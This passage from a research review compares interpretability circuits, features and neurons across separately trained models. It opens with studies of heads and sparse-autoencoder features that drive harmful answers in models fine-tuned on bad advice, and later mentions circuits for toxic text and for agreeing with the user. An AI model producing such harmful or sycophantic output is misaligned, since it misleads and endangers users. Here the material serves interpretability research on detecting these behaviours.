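| Financial model | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sports model | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Each model's own heads raised the probability of the harmful response, relative to the harmless one, by about 6% to 13% per token. On a separate set of ten prompts, fine-tuning as a whole shifted the preference by about 0.29, so the three heads account for perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the shift. Small differences per token can add up over a long answer, but the researchers didn't test whether transplants change what the models write.

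In the medical model, sports heads had a slightly smaller average effect than the model's own heads (0.055 versus 0.057), even though their recovery ratio was 1.19. The ratio can exceed 1 in this case because the researchers calculated it for each prompt and then averaged the results, and a prompt on which the target model's own heads have little effect can have a very high ratio. One such prompt had a ratio of 2.73.

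On one of the nine prompts, each model's own heads made the harmful response less likely, and so did every transplant. This supports the idea that the heads share a function, and it shows that they don't push towards harm on every prompt. A useful further control would be to transplant heads from a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. If those heads restored the preference just as well, the effect would have little to do with misalignment.

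We also can't tell from the financial and sports heads whether the pattern extends to insecure code, where the direction differed. An insecure-code model could use the same heads to write a different vector, or it could use different heads. Tracing its heads would distinguish these cases.

There is some evidence about new seeds, though it concerns features rather than attention heads. Arditi, an interpretability researcher, had studied misalignment features in a Llama and a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. In a follow-up comment, he reports fine-tuning each model with three seeds and listing the 200 sparse-autoencoder features that changed most. All three seeds shared 145 of the 200 in Llama and 158 in Qwen. Of the ten features he had linked to misalignment in each model, the three seeds shared all ten in Llama but only five in Qwen. He describes the experiments as preliminary.

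### Which weights does reinforcement learning change?

A shared base also lets researchers compare weights one by one. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

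To find out whether separate runs change the same weights, they used two overlap measures. If A and B are the sets of weights that two runs changed, the measures are

o₁ = |A ∩ B| / |A| and o₂ = |A ∩ B| / |B|.

o₁ is the share of the weights changed in A that also changed in B, and o₂ is the share of the weights changed in B that also changed in A. The chance level for o₁ is the share of all weights that changed in B, and for o₂ it is the share that changed in A.

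| What differed between the runs | o₁ (chance) | o₂ (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

In the last row, A is a run of DPO, which changed 12.9% of the weights, and B is a run of PRIME, another reinforcement-learning method, which changed 23.0%. Both runs changed about 7.6% of the model's weights in common, compared with 3.0% expected by chance. Both overlaps are about 2.6 times their chance levels because they describe the same shared weights, so they aren't separate evidence. DPO changed too few weights to cover more than 56% of PRIME's, so the 33.2% it did cover is a better result than it looks. These two runs started from a different base than the runs in the other rows, so we can't tell from the table how much each additional difference matters.

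Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the base model contains a partly transferable subnetwork. Rounding could explain some of the overlap more simply. The models store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, while near 0.001 they are about 0.000008 apart. A tiny update can therefore change a small weight but be lost to rounding in a large one. Both runs start from the same weights, so their updates will tend to survive rounding in the same places, whatever those weights do. A fairer baseline would use random weights from the base model that are similar in size to those that changed.

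The overlap also doesn't measure whether two runs moved a weight in the same direction. To test whether the changed weights are enough for learning, Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the base model and repeated the training on the same data, updating only the weights that had changed in a finished run. The new models performed as well as the originals or slightly better. To test transfer, one could restrict training with one seed to the weights that changed with another. If that worked no better than restricting it to a similar number of randomly chosen weights, the overlap would have little practical value.

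Training runs that change different weights can still have similar effects on activations. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze a base model and trained one vector per layer to imitate its reinforcement-trained version. Adding these vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. For a given base model and task, the vectors were broadly similar whether the imitated model had been trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

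Dissimilar steering vectors can also work. Cai and colleagues trained a second set perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. On a science test, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth 62.0%. Perpendicular vectors can therefore produce nearly the same improvement within a single model, so finding perpendicular vectors for a task in two models wouldn't show that the models solve it differently.

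### Features that recur without a detectable effect

Researchers often use a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to look for the effects of fine-tuning. It describes both models' activations with one list of feature strengths, but each feature has a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the base model, the feature seems specific to the fine-tuned model.

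Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, applied this method to Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics using GRPO with LoRA. Features specific to one model recurred across seeds, but on 100 problems, ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with ablating random features of matched magnitude.

Two comparisons of the base with itself help explain why. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. When the two sides received different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, although only one model was involved. These features were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison. A crosscoder can thus find the same features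 repeatedly because the two sides differ statistically in the same way each time, even if the features are unrelated to a learned skill.

The null result does not rule out small effects. If ablation had turned five correct answers out of 100 into wrong ones and corrected none, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. The mathematics features could also be redundant, like Cai and colleagues' perpendicular vectors, so that removing one group makes little difference.

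Other features that distinguish reinforcement-trained models do affect behavior. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics and examined questions that the trained model answered correctly but its base did not. They selected features that were more active in the trained model than in its base on those questions, across all their tasks. Disabling these features made the trained models worse at tasks outside their training, and amplifying them improved the base models. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report that a small set of features mediates tool use in Qwen2.5-3B.

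How the researchers chose the features may explain the difference. Fujisawa and Kondo selected features that belonged mostly to one model, whereas Shi and colleagues selected features that were more active when the trained model succeeded and the base model failed. The second method is more likely to find features that matter for the task, but it can also find by-products of success, so the ablation is still necessary.

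Stability can be a useful guide. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, features that reappear when researchers retrain an ordinary sparse autoencoder carry most of the information that matters for a model's predictions. But that finding covers all the features of one model, most of which come from pretraining. The features that distinguish a model from its base are a small, unusual subset and can be stable for other reasons.

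### Hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. They asked each question ten times and kept those that a model answered correctly either every time or never. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell the two groups apart using the activity of 348,160 neurons. Training penalised the probes for each neuron they used, so each probe used ten or fewer.

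The list from Gemma on general trivia and the list from MedGemma on biomedical questions shared three neurons (Jaccard overlap 0.23). Random lists of this size would almost never share even one. But it is hard to tell how much the change of model affected the overlap, because the questions differed too. Within Gemma alone, the trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons (overlap 0.29), so changing the model as well removed only about one more shared neuron.

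The probe can select different neurons even when the model and questions stay the same. When Cavus and colleagues refitted it on resampled data from one dataset, the lists of selected neurons overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69 on average. This is probably because the penalty favors keeping only one of two neurons that carry almost the same signal, and which one is kept depends on small changes in the data. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had left out.

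The probes transferred better than their lists of neurons. Cavus and colleagues tested each Gemma probe on the other datasets, measuring the probability that it ranked a random made-up answer above a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probes scored 0.63 to 0.87. The lists for biomedical questions and general web searches had no neurons in common, yet the web-search probe scored 0.81 on the biomedical questions. Many neurons seem to carry the same signal, and each fitted probe uses a few of them.

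These tests applied probes across datasets but not across models. Because Gemma and MedGemma share coordinates, one could run Gemma's trivia probe unchanged on MedGemma's answers to the same questions. This would test whether the signal survived medical training, and the result would not depend on which neurons a second fit happened to select.

The evidence that the neurons control hallucination is weaker. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy in both models, but it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused the models to make up answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% with its nine trivia neurons set to zero. Setting the random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. Doubling the nine neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. In MedGemma, setting seven neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%,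 and doubling their activity lowered it to 46.7%.

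## How can a real difference between circuits be told from an artefact of the method?

When two policies yield different circuits, the policies may work differently, or the difference may come from the extraction procedure. For example, when Cavus and colleagues refitted the hallucination probe on the same model with resampled data, it selected different neurons. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to know how much the extracted circuits vary when the network stays the same.

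### Several circuits in one network

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, each prompt contained a run of words, some filler and the start of the same run again, and the model had to supply the next word. The study varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and drew three fresh sets of examples for each of these five conditions.

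They tested the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, replacing each connection's activity with activity from a corrupted prompt. If this changed the model's output by less than a set threshold, they removed the connection. When two connections are interchangeable, removing one makes the other necessary, so small differences between examples can decide which one stays.

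In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for circuits from different bands, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of a separate mechanism for rare words. Only 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three of its extractions, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the examples used to extract the other two.

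The connections that distinguished each band also improved accuracy on the other bands. The researchers took a core of connections found in all five conditions, added one band's distinct connections, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

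These efficiencies may be too high. The paper defines distinct connections as those found in a single condition, but in all five models the reported gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. We would expect this if the test had added every connection outside the core, including many that several bands share. The scores for whole circuits avoid this problem. In the largest model, whole circuits averaged 0.88 on their own band and 0.86 on the others.

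In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task, which was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They extracted one circuit, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

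Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. Each circuit can do the task with the rest of the model switched off, but what remains of it doesn't maintain accuracy when the other is removed. This may be partly because the search favoured circuits whose removal causes failure. The result shows how different two working circuits can be, but circuits from ordinary repeated extractions would probably overlap more.

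### Testing every subset

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested uniqueness directly in three small language models. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, the model first has to identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity recorded while the model answered the simpler question of who the main character is. Across the three models, this switched the preferred answer to the intermediate one (here, from Scar to Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

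Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that switched the answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer.

| Model | Questions the full group switched | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
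| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results.

Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons can switch the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, a switch takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so two policies with identical circuits could seem to differ in how unique those circuits are just because one policy is more confident.

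"Transferable" in the paper's title refers to transfer between questions, not between networks. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets' effects ranked in nearly the same order. The full groups reversed the model's preference for the right answer on their own questions, but typically removed only 9% to 18% of it on different questions.

### Lists of features and steering vectors

A circuit's parts can also vary more than their combined direction. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They linked features in different layers that were active together and pointed in similar directions, and kept the links that were more common in prompts showing a target behaviour than in contrasting prompts. They then averaged the selected features in each layer to get a steering vector. The table compares two circuits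 built from different random samples of the prompts.

| | Toxic text | Agreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of links | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The vectors look more stable than the links, but averaging explains part of this. If two lists have the same number of features and share a fraction f of them, and all the features are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the lists' averages is f. A Jaccard overlap of 0.86 means about 92% of each list is shared, so the shared features alone could account for the cosine of 0.90 for toxic text. For agreeing with the user, an overlap of 0.62 means about 77% of each list is shared, which is well below the cosine of 0.97, so the features that differed probably pointed in similar directions, as the neurons of policies A and B did in the earlier example.

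Each figure comes from a single pair of samples. When Saadatinia and colleagues compared the same two samples with their original one, the links overlapped by only 0.43 for toxic text and 0.22 for agreement, and the cosines fell to 0.83 and 0.77. The results also depended on the choice of contrasting prompts. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the agreement circuit shared no links with the original, and steering had no effect on agreement.

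### What the comparison counts

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied how much such choices affect the overlap between networks. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some of the networks were dense and others had a fixed share of their weights held at zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit from each network:

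- a compact core that preserves the right answers
- a wider graph that also includes the parts feeding the core and reading from it
- a graph pruned until the loss reaches a set limit.

Sheng and Fu compared circuits in a dense network with those in a network that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the overlap in heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke those ties at random. An earlier abstract of their paper, published in July, had described the set of selected heads as stable.

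Tied scores can make two top-ten lists agree even when the networks share no important heads. Suppose only three of 128 heads matter in each network, the three are different in the two networks, and all the others score zero. Each top-ten list then needs seven more heads. If the software fills those places in numerical order, both lists may get the same seven, for a Jaccard overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. If it fills them at random, the lists share fewer than one head on average.

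The pruning threshold also changes the overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving to the next threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. When one circuit is three times the size of another, their overlap is only 0.33 even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The efficiency of connections across word frequencies changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

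The result also depends on which connections the researcher leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core from about 0.12 to 0.97. Such a permissive test could hide real differences between two circuits.

Even a high overlap between two networks' circuits may have little to do with the behaviour being studied. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models. When the circuits were made up of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, those for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under one extraction method. Circuits extracted for the same task by two different methods had an overlap of only 0.23. With the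 first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

Most of the shared parts were feed-forward blocks, which these models may need for almost anything. Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific, since removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. However, they varied between examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example.

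### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders add their own variation because they are also trained from random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between autoencoders for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. The disagreement was greater for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, than for autoencoders that use ReLU with a penalty on total activity.

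Two autoencoders can learn different features that span the same subspace. Suppose a network stores two related signals in a plane. One autoencoder may represent the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each direction's best match in the other pair then has a cosine of only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that autoencoders trained on a synthetic model recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features. In real language models, the unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

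A researcher who trains one autoencoder per policy can't tell this variation from a difference between the policies. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses a better design. It trains three autoencoders on each of several networks that solve differential equations, and repeats this for networks with different seeds. Features matched between autoencoders on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but by one measure the causal effects were similarly localised across network seeds. Recurrence alone wouldn't establish causal effects, as Fujisawa and Kondo's mathematics features showed.

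### A test protocol

The protocol proposed below applies lessons from the studies above to the robot. No published study of control policies appears to have carried out all of it.

1. **Train several policies.** Train at least five from different seeds and check that they avoid obstacles about equally well. Before looking at any circuits, fix the type of circuit, the pruning threshold, the unit of comparison and the rule for ties.
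2. **Extract each circuit more than once.** Use a fresh sample of observations each time, and a new autoencoder seed if the method needs an autoencoder. Three extractions from each of five policies make 15 circuits. Compare these individually, because keeping only the connections that most extractions agree on would hide the variation.
3. **Compare on shared inputs.** Pool observations from drives by all five policies. Match neurons or fit alignment maps on some drives, and test on others.
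4. **Run every source–target intervention.** Translate each policy's circuit into every other policy, then run the matched ablation and cross-network patching described earlier. Five policies give 20 combinations of different source and target, plus five in which a policy is tested against another extraction of its own circuit.
5. **Repeat the interventions with random parts.** Use random components of the same number and type from the same layers, and random directions of the same size.
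6. **Check that the method can find a known answer.** It should recover a circuit in a copy of the policy with its neurons shuffled, and report a difference between two policies built to work differently.

The interventions in step 4 have to run in both directions because circuits can transfer better one way than the other. In the largest Pythia model, circuits extracted on rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits extracted on common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from common words.

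The meaning of "the same size" in step 5 depends on whether the researcher removes a direction or patches it. If the layer's activity varies along only a few directions, removing a random direction may remove almost nothing, however long the vector is. A fairer control removes about as much variance as the obstacle direction does. For patching, the random vector should be as long as the change that the obstacle patch makes. In both cases, the researcher should use many random draws, since a single draw could be unusually harmless or harmful.

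Random controls can still miss a problem. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 selected neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model needed it but did not use it to represent the particular city. The same control for the robot would replace the circuit's activity in front of a box, first with its activity in front of a different box and then with its activity in an empty corridor. Only the second replacement should cause a collision.

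The second half of step 6 tests whether the method can detect a difference between circuits when one exists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the extraction method detected the difference in those models.

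### A normalised score

The repeated extractions and the random controls put a comparison between policies on a scale. One possible score is

(cross − chance) / (within − chance).

Here *cross* is the average similarity between circuits from different policies, *within* is the average similarity between circuits from repeated extractions on the same policy, and *chance* is the average similarity between random circuits of the same size. If these are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.05, the score is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 0.27. A score of 0 means that circuits from different policies are no more similar than random circuits, and 1 means that they are as similar as circuits from repeated extractions on the same policy.

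This formula is an illustration, not an established standard. Shi and colleagues describe a similar correction for whole-layer similarity. They subtract a chance threshold from the observed score, then divide by the gap between that threshold and the highest possible score. With a maximum of 1, the numbers above would give 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. Their version would count inconsistency in the method as a difference between the policies.

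The Pythia circuits illustrate the correction, with bands of word frequency in place of policies. In the largest model the overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them, and in the smallest it was 0.763 and 0.795. Random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by roughly 0.01 in the largest model and 0.18 in the smallest. Subtracting this chance overlap from both figures, then dividing the between-band result by the within-band result, gives a score of about 0.95 in both models. The largest model's circuits therefore don't seem more dependent on word frequency, despite their lower overlap between bands.

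The score becomes unreliable when repeated extractions agree only slightly more than chance. If chance is 0.05 and *within* is 0.08, raising *cross* from 0.06 to 0.07 doubles the score from 0.33 to 0.67. The method is then too noisy to compare the policies, and the researcher should improve it first.

A high score can also come from parts that every behaviour uses. Suppose *cross* is 0.55 and *within* is 0.60, which gives a score of 0.91 with random circuits as the baseline. If the robot's circuits for avoiding obstacles and for steering towards the goal overlap by 0.54, nearly all of that agreement could come from such parts. Using 0.54 as the baseline reduces the score to 0.01/0.06, or 0.17.

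The researcher can calculate separate scores for neuron overlap, directions and the effects of interventions. Two policies could score 0.27 on neurons and 0.9 on interventions, which would suggest that they perform the same function with different neurons. For interventions, *within* should be the effect of the circuit from a second extraction, tested in the policy it came from, and *chance* should be the effect of the random controls. A low score may still come from a poor alignment map, because only comparisons between policies use one. The researcher can test for this with the shuffled copy in step 6.

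### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Five policies form ten pairs, and each policy appears in four of them, so one odd training run affects four of the ten scores. A researcher who treats the scores as independent will therefore be overconfident.

Suppose policies A, B, D and E have similar circuits and C does not. The six pairs without C score 0.8 and the four pairs with C score 0.2, so the average is 0.56. The four low scores all come from one unusual policy, so they are not independent evidence that circuits often fail to transfer. Leaving out C raises the average to 0.8, while leaving out any other policy lowers it to 0.5.

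Suppose a pair's score is the overall average plus one random amount for each of its two policies, and each amount has variance σ². A single pair's score then has variance 2σ². The average of ten independent pairs would have variance 2σ²/10, or 0.2σ². If the ten pairs are instead drawn from only five policies, the average has variance 4σ²/5, or 0.8σ². The true standard error is therefore twice the standard error calculated as if the pairs were independent. The discrepancy is smaller if each pair also varies for reasons of its own.

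The same problem arises when comparing questions. Yavuz computes confidence intervals for transfer between questions by resampling pairs of questions, and notes that the intervals are not adjusted for pairs that share a question.

The researcher should therefore resample whole policies, or leave out one policy at a time and see how much the average changes. Running more extractions or test drives makes each pair's score more precise, but to learn how often circuits transfer between training runs, she has to train more policies.
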